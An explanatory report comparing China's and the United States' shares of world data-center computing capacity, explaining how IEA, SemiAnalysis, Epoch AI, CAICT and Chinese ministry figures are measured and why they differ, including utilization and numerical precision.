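# China's share of the world's data-center computing capacity, compared with the United States, and whether China has a surplus

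## What is counted when a country's computing capacity is measured?

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers for people to use remotely. Companies make and run most AI models in data centers, so governments and researchers often compare countries by their data-center computing capacity. The United States ranks first and China second on the usual measures, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. The United States used about 44 percent of the world's data-center electricity in 2024 and about 46 percent in 2025, while China used about a quarter in both years. In AI chips, the United States leads by five to one or more. Since the building boom of 2023 and 2024, many reports have described new computing sites in China as little used.

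### Inside a data center

Most of the computing equipment is servers, computers that sit in racks about the size of a large refrigerator. A conventional server uses central processing units (CPUs), which handle varied tasks such as loading a web page or looking up a bank balance. An accelerated server adds AI chips, or accelerators, which do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The best-known accelerators are the American company Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), and the Chinese company Huawei makes the Ascend line.

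High-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips with very wide connections, sits next to the AI chip. The AI chip can calculate only as fast as this memory supplies it with data. Switches and cables link the servers, which matters a great deal when thousands of chips work on one job. Storage drives hold the data, cooling equipment removes the heat, and batteries and generators provide backup power.

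According to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*, servers use around 60 percent of the electricity in a modern data center, storage about 5 percent and networking up to 5 percent. Cooling uses about 7 percent in efficient "hyperscale" data centers, the very large sites run by companies like Amazon and Google, and over 30 percent in some of the less efficient ones that ordinary businesses run for themselves.

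### Buildings, power, arithmetic and chips

"Capacity" can refer to at least four different quantities. Buildings are the easiest to count, but their number is the least informative measure, because a bank's server room and a campus that draws as much power as a city each count once. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data-center projects outside the United States, some of them still in planning. US companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but 48 percent when projects are weighted by investment value.

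Computing capacity is most often measured by power, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one nuclear reactor. Installed capacity is the power that the equipment now in place can draw. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) gives a world total of 114 GW for 2025. Of this, 82 GW is IT capacity, which covers servers, storage and network equipment but not cooling and other support. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity use of its IT equipment. The IEA estimates a PUE of 1.47 for China and 1.30 for the United States, so China's share is slightly larger when the count includes cooling and other support.

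Installed capacity leaves out empty racks and halls. The IEA includes them in a separate measure, maximum designed capacity, which is what a facility could support if its operator filled it completely. A new hall with a power supply but no servers adds to designed capacity but not to installed capacity.

Electricity use, in terawatt-hours (TWh), is the energy the equipment consumed over a period. One gigawatt of equipment running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 8.76 TWh, so the world's 114 GW could have used about 1,000 TWh in 2025. The IEA estimates that it actually used 485 TWh.

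Some power figures cover only the chips. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, calculates the power of a stock of chips by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's rated maximum draw. A working data center draws roughly twice as much, because its servers, network and cooling also use power. Comparing one country's chip power with another's data-center power therefore gives a result that is off by a factor of about two.

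Arithmetic speed comes closer to what AI developers want. It is measured in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second, where an operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. National totals usually appear in EFLOPS, and one EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. These figures depend on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. The FP32 format uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16, and many AI developers now work with 8. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, so the same machines can be correctly reported as 100 EFLOPS at FP32 or about 200 EFLOPS at FP16. Readers need to know the precision of each total to compare them.

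Capacity figures are also usually theoretical. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) defines a system's performance as the sum of its chips' advertised maximum speeds. Real programs run below that maximum, sometimes far below it.

Counting in H100 equivalents avoids long numbers. The H100 is an Nvidia GPU, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents. An H100 does about two million billion 8-bit operations a second, so roughly 500 H100s make one EFLOPS at that precision. The measure is still based on specifications and ignores differences in memory and software. The sales estimates used to calculate it are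 also uncertain, with most of Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals spanning about a factor of two.

### Two sites with equal power

In a hypothetical example, two data centers each have 100 megawatts (MW), or 0.1 gigawatts, of IT power. One holds 40,000 recent chips. Each chip needs 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, and calculates as fast as three H100s, so the site has 120,000 H100 equivalents. The other holds 50,000 older chips that each need 2 kilowatts and match one H100, so it has 50,000 H100 equivalents. The sites have equal power and the second has more chips, but the first can do 2.4 times as much arithmetic.

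Real data centers differ by about as much in computing per megawatt. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 170 MW of IT power and runs on Ascend chips, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates are equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2, which the American company SpaceXAI has in Memphis, Tennessee, has 946 MW and Nvidia chips equivalent to about 1,112,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. That is about 480 H100 equivalents per megawatt in Horinger and nearly 1,200 in Memphis. If these were the world's only data centers, China would have 15 percent of the power and 7 percent of the computing.

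Epoch AI infers these numbers from satellite images, cooling equipment, company statements and the chips it believes each site uses, so they could be quite wrong. Another of its summaries gives different figures for Colossus 2, 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100 equivalents, but almost the same ratio of computing to power. The same summary shows that one US site can have more power than another but less computing. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, has 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100 equivalents, while Oracle's Abilene site, which serves OpenAI, has 824 MW and 1,019,000.

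### Location, ownership and use

A country's share also depends on how machines are assigned to countries. If a company in Beijing rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center from an American cloud company, the chips belong in Malaysia's total when counted by location, America's when counted by ownership, and China's when counted by use.

The IEA's regional totals follow location. They are the right figures for a grid planner, but they can mislead about control, since US companies operate nearly half of the data-center investment outside the United States that Richardson and colleagues found. (An operator in their study either runs the site or provides its cloud services, and need not own the building.)

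When Epoch AI counts ownership, it credits rented computing to the cloud company, not the customer. Its "China" category covers chips that mainland Chinese companies bought through official channels, whether or not the state has a stake in them. It excludes computing those companies rent abroad, and Epoch AI estimates smuggled chips separately. On this basis, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. China's share is higher when computing is counted by location. A summary on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page estimates that about 10 percent of AI computing since 2022 has ended up in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The two estimates use different data and cover different periods, so the gap between them does not measure how much foreign companies own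 in China.

The computing capacity that a country's developers use is the hardest to count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, the most of the five developers it covers, all of them American. There is no matching estimate for Chinese developers, who may use more computing than Chinese companies own if they rent a lot of it abroad.

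### How full and how busy

None of these counts measures how much the machines are used. The utilization rate is the share of installed computing power that does work over a period. The take-up rate is the share of a data center's space or power that customers have filled with equipment. For example, the development zone around Huawei's Horinger site has a reported rack occupancy, a kind of take-up rate, of about 76 percent. About a quarter of the racks are therefore empty, but the figure doesn't measure how heavily the equipment in the rest is used.

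The IEA also publishes a capacity factor, which is the average power that data centers draw divided by their installed capacity. It moves with utilization but is a different number, because a server with nothing to do still draws power. The IEA's formula for a server is:

average power = idle power + utilization rate × (maximum power − idle power)

Two hypothetical data halls show how much the rates can differ. Each has room for 100 MW of IT equipment, and both use the same type of server, which draws 20 percent of its rated power when idle and 80 percent when fully busy.

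| | Crowded hall | Sparse hall |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment installed | 90 MW | 30 MW |
| Take-up rate | 90% | 30% |
| Utilization rate | 20% | 90% |
| Capacity factor | 32% | 74% |
| Average power draw | 29 MW | 22 MW |
| Equipment doing work, on average | 18 MW | 27 MW |

The crowded hall has three times as much equipment and uses about 30 percent more electricity, but it does a third less work. Its surplus is idle chips, which the IEA counts as installed capacity, unlike the sparse hall's surplus, which is empty space. A country with many crowded halls would have a larger share of the world's data-center power capacity, and even of its electricity use, than of the computing completed.

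For 2025 the IEA gives a capacity factor of 48 percent for China and 50 percent for the United States, but these figures do not establish whether Chinese machines are nearly as busy as American ones. The IEA takes its utilization rates and idle-power ratios from estimates for the United States and applies them to other countries, so a glut of idle chips in China would leave the IEA's figure for China roughly unchanged.

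### Training and inference

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of its internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. A large training run occupies thousands of closely linked chips for weeks or months.

Inference means running a trained model to answer a question or perform a task. The computing load rises and falls with demand, and operators can divide it among many sites.

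AI companies need computing for both training and inference. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing in 2025 for inference and half for research and development, which includes training. Epoch AI considers its conversions of chips into H100 equivalents most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Memory speed often matters more in inference, so two chips with the same H100 rating can perform quite differently.

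US export controls restrict which AI chips Chinese companies can buy. If China already has about a quarter of the world's data-center power and some of it is idle, how badly do its AI developers need more chips?

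## Where do the figures of 44 percent and one-quarter come from?

Both figures are shares of data-center electricity use, and both come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which collects energy statistics and advises governments. Its report *Energy and AI* (IEA, 2025) estimated that American data centers used around 180 TWh in 2024, nearly 45 percent of the world total, and that Chinese ones used about 100 TWh, or around 25 percent. An annex to *Key questions on energy and AI*, published the next year, gave more exact figures of 183 TWh for the United States and 102 TWh for China, out of 416 TWh worldwide, which works out to 44.0 and 24.5 percent.

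People often quote the two figures as shares of "capacity". This makes little difference, because the IEA annex gives nearly the same shares for installed power.

| Measure | Year | World | United States | China | US share | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use (TWh) | 2024 | 416 | 183 | 102 | 44% | 25% |
| Electricity use (TWh) | 2025 | 485 | 224 | 117 | 46% | 24% |
| Total installed capacity (GW) | 2024 | 97 | 42 | 24 | 43% | 25% |
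| Total installed capacity (GW) | 2025 | 114 | 52 | 28 | 46% | 25% |
| IT capacity (GW) | 2024 | 68 | 31 | 16 | 46% | 24% |
| IT capacity (GW) | 2025 | 82 | 39 | 19 | 48% | 23% |

The IEA rounds these capacities to whole gigawatts, so a difference of one percentage point between rows means little, but the American share rose by more than that. Data centers worldwide used 69 TWh more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, with US sites adding 41 TWh and Chinese sites 15 TWh. China had been catching up between 2015 and 2024, when its data-center electricity use grew 15 percent a year, compared with 12 percent in the United States, and its share of the world total rose from under 20 percent.

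Most of this electricity has little to do with AI. The IEA estimates that accelerated servers used only 15 percent of data-center electricity in 2024. This is a rough measure of AI's share, since some AI runs on conventional servers and some accelerated servers do other work, such as scientific simulation. The IEA also found that electricity use in AI-focused data centers rose 50 percent in 2025, compared with 17 percent for all data centers. Still, the 44 percent and one-quarter figures mostly compare how much ordinary computing the two countries host, such as websites, payment systems, company databases and video.

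### How the IEA estimates a country's share

Very few governments make data-center operators report their electricity use, so nobody has measured the world total. The IEA models it instead, starting from equipment sales, with a method that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory developed over the past two decades.

The market-research firm IDC supplies yearly figures for server shipments. The IEA's modelers check these against data from other firms and work out how many servers are still in place from an estimate of how long they last. They multiply that stock by the peak power each kind of server draws in operation, which differs from the maximum on its label, especially for servers with AI chips. They estimate storage from drive shipments, and network equipment from the number of ports on the servers. The result for 2025 is 82 GW of IT capacity worldwide.

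Next the modelers divide the 82 GW among regions, relying mainly on IDC's regional breakdown. For finer detail they add a 2016 World Bank index of digital adoption, estimates of data-center revenue in each market, and databases of construction projects. They assign 19 GW to China and 39 GW to the United States.

The third step adds the electricity used for cooling, power supply and lighting by applying the power usage effectiveness (PUE) ratio. The IEA's world averages for 2025 are 1.13 for hyperscale sites, 1.49 for colocation and service-provider sites, which rent space or machines to other companies, and 1.89 for enterprise sites, which businesses run for themselves. Within each type, the IEA's model varies PUE by region only according to the need for cooling. China's average of 1.47, against 1.30 for the United States, therefore reflects its climate and mix of data-center types, not measurements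 of efficiency at Chinese sites.

The last step turns power into energy. For each type of data center, the modelers set a utilization rate and an idle power level, and these determine how much of its maximum the equipment draws on average. Enterprise sites have average utilization below 20 percent, while well-run hyperscale sites reach up to 50 percent. For all Chinese data centers together, the outcome is a capacity factor of 48 percent. The whole calculation for China in 2025 fits on two lines:

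19 GW of IT equipment × 1.47 = 28 GW in total

28 GW × 8,760 hours × 48 percent = about 118 TWh

The published figure is 117 TWh, and rounding explains the difference.

The three measures in the table are thus a single estimate in different units. If the regional split assigns China too many servers, its IT capacity, total capacity and electricity use will all be too high, so the agreement between the rows doesn't show that any of them is right. The evidence on China is also weakest for this split, and in 2025 the IEA itself warned of "substantial data gaps" in estimating the country's consumption.

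The other weak point is the use of US figures for server utilization, lifespan, and power use. If many Chinese servers were idle and the capacity factor was 40 percent instead of 48, China's data centers would have used about 98 TWh in 2025, or 21 percent of the electricity used by the world's data centers. The drop would be fairly small because a modern server still draws around 35 percent of its rated power when idle. The tables are therefore reasonable evidence of how much equipment China has, but they contain no information about how busy it is.

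### A second 44 percent

In August 2025 a graphic by Dorothy Neufeld of the website Visual Capitalist spread widely online. Citing the IEA, it listed 53.7 GW of installed data-center capacity in the United States in 2024, or 44 percent of the world total, which implies a total of about 122 GW. *Mapping Data Center Capacity Around The World* (Durden, 2025) carried the text on the ZeroHedge blog. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, has published the same set of figures in full: 122 GW worldwide, with 53.7 GW in the United States, 31.9 GW in China and 11.9 GW in the European Union. China's share is therefore 26 percent.

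These shares look familiar, but the graphic's gigawatt figures are between a quarter and a third higher than the IEA's, which for 2024 are 97 GW worldwide, 42 GW in the United States and 24 GW in China. A mix-up of years cannot explain the difference, because even the IEA's total for 2025, 114 GW, is lower than the graphic's. A companion graphic on Voronoi, a platform for data graphics, uses that IEA total for 2025, so the two graphics together would imply that the world's data-center capacity shrank during a building boom.

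The most likely explanation is that the 122 GW figure measures maximum designed capacity, which the IEA's tables leave out. Designed capacity should exceed installed capacity because many data centers are partly empty and new ones take months or years to fill. Technology Magazine's *AI and Energy* describes the data-center capacity maps that the IEA also publishes in its online Energy and AI Observatory, and a map made from a list of sites could easily record the capacity each site was designed for.

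This is still a guess. Neufeld called the figures "installed capacity", and the description of the data file accompanying the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) mentions installed capacity but not designed capacity. The IEA's definitions don't settle it either. One sentence in the report describes designed capacity as "in many instances" smaller than total installed capacity, so either the designed figure leaves out cooling or the sentence is a mistake.

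Whatever the 122 GW measures, the two sets of numbers should not be mixed. Dividing 53.7 GW by the IEA's 97 GW gives an American share of 55 percent, and the same error gives China a third of the world's capacity. The graphic's page on Voronoi (2025) also includes the claim that 80 percent of China's new data-center infrastructure is unused. That claim cannot come from the IEA's tables, which don't count empty halls or idle chips.

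### Counting buildings

The research firm SemiAnalysis lists individual sites and adds them up, whereas the IEA estimates the world's servers and then assigns them to countries. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* tracks more than 5,000 facilities using property records, permits, power use, freedom-of-information requests and satellite images. It measures critical IT power, the power available to computing equipment, in hyperscale and colocation sites.

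The model left out China until September 2026, when Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, added more than 1,000 Chinese facilities from over 60 operators. They put China's existing capacity at over 24 GW, not counting about 20 GW of projects with delivery dates and another 30 GW or so of announced projects. They estimate 56 GW for the United States at the end of 2026. Adding about 15 GW in the rest of Asia and the Pacific, 14 GW in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 2 GW in Latin America brings the world total to around 111 GW. The United States has half and China about 22 percent.

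This building count is the best check on the IEA's figure for China. The IEA uses SemiAnalysis data to cross-check its server shipments, but the Chinese building count came out months after the IEA's tables, so the tables cannot depend on it. The two methods are quite different, and they put China's share at 22 to 25 percent. Everlyn and colleagues track the capacity that builders have delivered, whether or not it is in use, and they report high vacancy in Chinese data centers, so some of their 24 GW probably has no servers in it. That empty space, along with the new sites that opened in 2026, would help explain why their total exceeds the IEA's 19 GW of installed IT equipment for 2025.

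Other firms' counts are similar. The consulting firm McKinsey gives 36 GW for the United States and 20 GW for China in 2025, out of 83 GW worldwide. It includes hyperscale and colocation sites but not enterprise data centers, which are companies' own server rooms. The IEA's world total for the same types of sites, including cooling, is 85 GW. Axios (2026) reports that the Norwegian research firm Rystad Energy gives the United States 42 percent of installed capacity in 2025, double mainland China's share.

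The American lead is wider when only hyperscale data centers are counted. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* gives the United States 54 percent of hyperscale capacity at the end of 2024. China and Europe each had about a third of the rest, or roughly 15 percent of the total. By the third quarter of 2025 the American share was 55 percent, up from 52 percent three years earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*.

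China's share is lower on this count partly because of who owns its data centers. Synergy tracks 21 large cloud and internet companies, and TechInsights' *US Hyperscalers Now Drive 15 of the World’s Top 20 Datacenter Markets* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone have 57 percent of the world's hyperscale capacity. State-owned telephone companies own about a third of China's data-center capacity, according to SemiAnalysis, and Synergy's total probably includes their buildings only where a large internet company rents them.

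| Count | What it covers | Year | World (GW) | US (GW) | China (GW) | US share | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | All installed equipment, with cooling | 2025 | 114 | 52 | 28 | 46% | 25% |
| IEA | Installed IT equipment only | 2025 | 82 | 39 | 19 | 48% | 23% |
| McKinsey | Hyperscale and colocation | 2025 | 83 | 36 | 20 | 43% | 24% |
| Rystad, in Axios | Installed capacity | 2025 | – | – | – | 42% | 21% |
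| Everlyn and colleagues | IT power, hyperscale and colocation | 2026 | about 111 | 56 | over 24 | 50% | 22% |
| Neufeld, in Durden | Possibly designed capacity | 2024 | about 122 | 53.7 | 31.9 | 44% | 26% |
| Synergy Research Group | Hyperscale IT power | 2024 | – | – | – | 54% | about 15% |

### Why China's figure varies threefold

One other count looks far out of line with the rest. The International Data Center Authority (IDCA), a think tank, put the world's data-center capacity at 67.7 GW in 2026, with 29.2 GW in the United States and only 8.5 GW in China, according to Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report*. The IEA's figure for China is more than three times as high.

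The units explain most of the gap. *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%* (Storrow, 2026) reports the IDCA's figures for electricity use as 256 TWh for the United States and 74.4 TWh for China. Averaged over the 8,760 hours of a year, those amounts equal 29.2 GW and 8.5 GW. The IDCA's capacity figures therefore measure the average power that data centers draw, and the equipment in them could draw about twice as much. The IEA's 117 TWh for China averages 13.4 GW, so on the same basis the IEA's figure is about 1.6 times the IDCA's, not 3.3 times.

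That remaining difference is a real disagreement about how much electricity China's data centers use. A third estimate, from the Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy industry, is much higher than the other two. Its *Statistical Review of World Energy* covered data centers for the first time in 2026. It puts their worldwide use in 2025 at 788 TWh (Evans and Nam 2026, *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*), including nearly 313 TWh in the United States (McCarthy 2026, *Data centers use more power in the US*). BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, gives the shares as 40 percent for the United States, 26 percent for China and 18 percent for Europe, which makes about 205 TWh for China.

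| Electricity use in 2025 | World (TWh) | US (TWh) | China (TWh) | US share | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 485 | 224 | 117 | 46% | 24% |
| IDCA, in Storrow and Computer Weekly | about 593 | 256 | 74 | 43% | 13% |
| Energy Institute, in BOFIT, Evans and Nam and McCarthy | 788 | 313 | about 205 | 40% | 26% |

The estimates all describe the same year and quantity, but the highest is 1.4 times the lowest for the United States and nearly 2.8 times the lowest for China. The American share of about 44 percent is fairly reliable, since all three estimates lie between 40 and 46 percent. China's share of about one-quarter is less certain, and rests on two estimates that give similar shares but differ by 88 TWh in the amount.

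The IDCA's figure for China is probably too low. Its numbers for other countries suggest that it divides the world total very differently from the IEA. For example, it gives Germany an average draw of 5.5 GW, or about 48 TWh a year, while the IEA gives all of Europe 72 TWh. Building counts also suggest that the figure for China is too low. If China has 24 GW of IT power, as SemiAnalysis found, an average draw of 8.5 GW including cooling would mean that its data centers ran at about a quarter of their maximum power. That could happen if the sites were largely empty or idle, but the IDCA would need direct evidence of this.

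The IEA's own estimates have also changed a great deal. Its *Electricity 2024* report, quoted in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024), projected that China's data centers would use about 300 TWh by 2026. The agency's current estimate for 2025 is 117 TWh, and no plausible growth in one year would make up the difference. Most of the change must come from a revised estimate of how much computing equipment China had or how much electricity that equipment used.

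Estimates of data-center capacity agree more closely for the United States than for China because more of the evidence is public. The largest US data-center owners are listed companies that publish accounts, and analysts can request permits and utility records. Everlyn and colleagues point out that the biggest tenant in China is ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, which occupies roughly a fifth of the country's delivered capacity and rents nearly all of that space. Several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most of the primary sources are in Chinese. By their count, published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15, far more than the figures here do.

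A smaller uncertainty is that all of these national totals leave out the data centers that Chinese companies rent abroad. SemiAnalysis expects those leases to double between 2026 and 2029 to nearly 4 GW, which implies about 2 GW in 2026. Adding that 2 GW would raise the SemiAnalysis figure for China by less than a tenth. Counting overseas capacity would matter more for AI, because Chinese companies also rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Western cloud providers, which the 2 GW excludes.

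## How does the Chinese government count computing power?

The Chinese government publishes national totals of arithmetic speed in EFLOPS, whereas the IEA and SemiAnalysis measure data centers in watts. The official total was 246 EFLOPS in June 2024, 788 in June 2025 and 1,590 at the end of 2025. Officials changed both what they count and the numerical precision they use over this period, so the three totals do not show how fast Chinese computing grew.

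### Who publishes the figures

Officials at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees China's telecommunications and computing industries, announce national computing-power totals at press conferences and trade events. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry, estimates the world total and each country's share. The National Data Administration, a newer agency, publishes a yearly report on China's digital development.

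CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) sorts computing power into three kinds by hardware. General (or "basic") computing comes from servers with ordinary CPUs, intelligent computing from AI chips, and supercomputing from large machines for science and engineering. The count leaves out personal computers and phones, as well as Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

The three kinds of computing usually use different precisions. CAICT counts general computing at FP32. Intelligent computing mostly uses FP16 or shorter formats, and supercomputer rankings use the 64-bit format FP64 because scientific work needs more exact numbers. CAICT converts intelligent computing and supercomputing to FP32 and adds up all three. Since 2025 the ministry has instead announced intelligent computing separately, at FP16.

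### Standard racks

Officials also report the number of "standard racks" in use. A standard rack is a unit of power equal to 2.5 kilowatts, so one cabinet of AI servers that needs 40 kilowatts counts as 16. China had over 8.1 million standard racks at the end of 2023 (gov.cn, 2024) and over 13.73 million at the end of 2025 (Global Times, 2026).

At 2.5 kilowatts each, 13.73 million racks would come to about 34 GW, far more than the 19 GW of IT equipment that the IEA estimates for China in 2025. The difference is probably mostly unfilled racks, since those in working data centers are counted as "in use." CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书* (2025), a "blue book" on advanced computing, gives an average take-up rate of nearly 60 percent at the end of 2023. If that rate still held two years later, the filled racks would account for about 21 GW, close to the IEA's figure.

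The official electricity figure is harder to reconcile. CAICT's *中国绿色算力发展研究报告* (2024), a report on energy use in computing, puts the consumption of the 8.1 million racks at 150 TWh in 2023, or 1.6 percent of China's electricity. The IEA estimates only 102 TWh for the following year. CAICT may have assumed that equipment always draws its full rated power. With 60 percent of the racks filled and a PUE of 1.42, the national average that Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) reports for mid-2025, that assumption gives:

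8.1 million × 2.5 kW × 60 percent × 1.42 × 8,760 hours = about 151 TWh

Real servers rarely draw their full rated power, so 150 TWh is probably too high.

### The official totals

| Date | EFLOPS | What it covers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 180 | All three kinds | Probably FP32 |
| End of 2023 | 230 | All three kinds | FP32 |
| June 2024 | 246 | All three kinds | Probably FP32 |
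| End of 2024 | 280 | All three kinds | Probably FP32 |
| June 2025 | 788 | Intelligent computing | FP16 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | Intelligent computing | Almost certainly FP16 |
| June 2026 (ministry) | 2,185 | Intelligent computing | FP16 |
| June 2026 (National Institute of Data Development) | 2,400 | Intelligent computing | Probably FP16 |

The government changed how it counts intelligent computing, its term for AI computing, in the first half of 2025. China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) reports that intelligent computing made up 90 of the country's 280 EFLOPS at the end of 2024. Six months later a vice minister announced 788 EFLOPS, which Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, identifies as an FP16 figure. Chinese companies cannot have increased their AI computing nearly ninefold in half a year. IDC and the server maker Inspur had already counted 725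 EFLOPS of intelligent computing for 2024, as the journalist 谷 (2025) reported, which fits the ministry's new figure but not its old one.

Growth since then is easier to measure. Xinhua (2026) reports 2,185 EFLOPS at FP16 at the end of June 2026, up 177 percent from a year earlier. That increase implies about 789 EFLOPS in June 2025, consistent with the earlier figure of 788.

Official counts still differ by about a tenth. Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes Hu Jianbo, head of the National Institute of Data Development, as giving 2,400 EFLOPS for the same date. His growth rate of 50.9 percent since the end of 2025 implies a starting point of 1,590 EFLOPS, the National Data Administration's count. The apparent doubling from 788 to 1,590 EFLOPS in the second half of 2025 therefore compares two agencies' counts and probably overstates the growth a little.

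### Why totals at different precision cannot be compared

In October 2023 six government bodies issued MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), which set a target of over 300 EFLOPS by 2025. The target covers all three kinds of computing, with intelligent computing to supply 35 percent, or 105 EFLOPS, so the reported 1,590 EFLOPS is not directly comparable with it, though more than five times as large. The plan does not specify a precision, but its targets are almost certainly in FP32, because its 2023 target of 220 EFLOPS is close to the 230 EFLOPS that the ministry then reported at FP32.

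A fair comparison would convert the 1,590 EFLOPS to FP32. The usual rule is to halve the figure, which gives 795 EFLOPS, but this rule often fails for AI chips. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second at FP16 but only 67 trillion at true FP32, because the circuits that do most of its AI arithmetic work on shorter numbers. (Nvidia's TF32 format runs at half the FP16 speed, but it calculates with fewer than 32 bits.) If every chip in China were an H100, the 1,590 EFLOPS would come to only about 108 EFLOPS at true FP32.

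So the same machines could have exceeded the 105 EFLOPS target more than sevenfold or only just met it. China's data centers hold many kinds of chips with different ratios, so working out the right answer requires knowing the mix and the ministry's conversion method.

The figures for 2024 are more comparable, and they show China slightly ahead of its plan rather than overshooting it fivefold. Total computing power was 280 EFLOPS against a target of 260, and intelligent computing made up 32 percent of it, against a planned 30 percent.

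A change in precision could also explain the jump from 90 to 788 EFLOPS. Switching from true FP32 to FP16 might account for all of it. Under the simple halving rule, however, the switch would only double the figure, so the ministry must also have started counting more machines. Its older totals did leave many out. For the end of 2023, CAICT gives the ministry's 230 EFLOPS for computing "infrastructure" and its own estimate of 435 EFLOPS for all computing equipment in China, both at FP32. CAICT's estimate includes 289 EFLOPS of intelligent computing, about three times the 90 EFLOPS the ministry reported a year later.

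Even counts of buildings depend on definitions. The 2023 edition of CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书* lists 25 AI computing centers in operation in June 2023 and just over 20 under construction. The blue book lists 60 completed centers by the end of that year, each with more than 500 AI chips. That is more than the number in operation and under construction six months earlier, so the definition probably changed. The 60 centers already exceeded the action plan's target of 50 for 2025.

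### China's share of the world total

Chinese sources have published very different shares for the two countries.

| Data for | Source | China, all computing | US, all computing | China, intelligent | US, intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CAICT, 2021 white paper | 31% | 36% | 52% | 19% |
| 2022 | CAICT, 2023 white paper | 33% | 34% | 39% | 31% |
| 2023 | CAICT, 2025 blue book | 31% | 41% | 33% | 43% |
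| June 2024 | CAICT, in Che | 26% | – | – | – |
| September 2026 | Wu Hequan, in Li | 21% (kind not stated) | 46% (kind not stated) | – | – |

CAICT's white papers and blue book estimate the world total from sales, much as the IEA does. CAICT takes the number of servers shipped each year from IDC and Gartner, another market-research firm, and assumes that a server lasts six years. The formula is:

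computing power = sum over the last six years of (servers shipped that year × average computing power of a server that year)

CAICT applies the formula separately to general servers and AI servers, then adds the capacity of supercomputers on the TOP500, a public ranking of the world's fastest machines. The worldwide total for 2023 is 1,397 EFLOPS, made up of 497 from general computing, 875 from intelligent computing and 25 from supercomputing. China's total is 435 EFLOPS.

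The formula counts servers up to six years old in full and excludes older ones, whether or not they are running. The result also depends heavily on the average computing power of an AI server, and these servers range from machines with a few small chips to machines with eight H100s. CAICT's totals imply an average of about 254 trillion operations per second at FP32 for the 1.14 million AI servers shipped in China over the six years to 2023. If American buyers bought more of the powerful servers than CAICT assumed, its estimate of the American share is too low.

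The figures of 39 percent for China and 31 percent for the United States are for the end of 2022. CAICT's next edition put the United States ahead, with American intelligent computing rising from about 140 to 376 EFLOPS during 2023 and China's rising from 179 to 289. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, still use the 2022 figures to argue that China has "notable advantages" in the volume of AI computing. They cite the 2021 white paper, but it gives 52 percent for China and 19 percent for the United States.

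Part of the fall in China's share from 52 percent may come from a change of method, since the 2021 edition added up shipments of AI chips and later editions used AI servers. The method did not change during the fall from 39 to 33 percent, so that fall is better evidence that the United States was pulling ahead.

The 26 percent share must be based on a narrower world total than the 31 percent for 2023, so it does not show that China's share fell. *Tech war* (Che, 2024) reports it alongside China's total of 246 EFLOPS, which implies a world total of about 946 EFLOPS. But CAICT had estimated 1,397 EFLOPS for the world half a year earlier, and 246 is only 18 percent of that. The narrower total may count only computing in data centers, as the ministry's own figures do.

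The most recent shares come from Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who gave them at an industry conference in September 2026. Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reports no method for them. If Wu meant all computing power, they would continue the trend in CAICT's estimates. They are close to those in the IEA's and SemiAnalysis' counts of electrical capacity. Wu's share for China is much higher than Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies own about 5 percent of the world's AI computing, which leaves out ordinary servers.

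### Converting EFLOPS into H100 equivalents

The official totals for intelligent computing are easier to picture as a number of chips. An H100 does about one PFLOPS, a million billion operations per second, at FP16. One EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS, so:

1,590 EFLOPS = 1,590,000 PFLOPS = about 1.6 million H100 equivalents

The ministry's total for June 2026 converts to about 2.2 million H100 equivalents. That total differs from Hu's by 215 EFLOPS, or more than 200,000 H100 equivalents, which is about two and a half times the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site.

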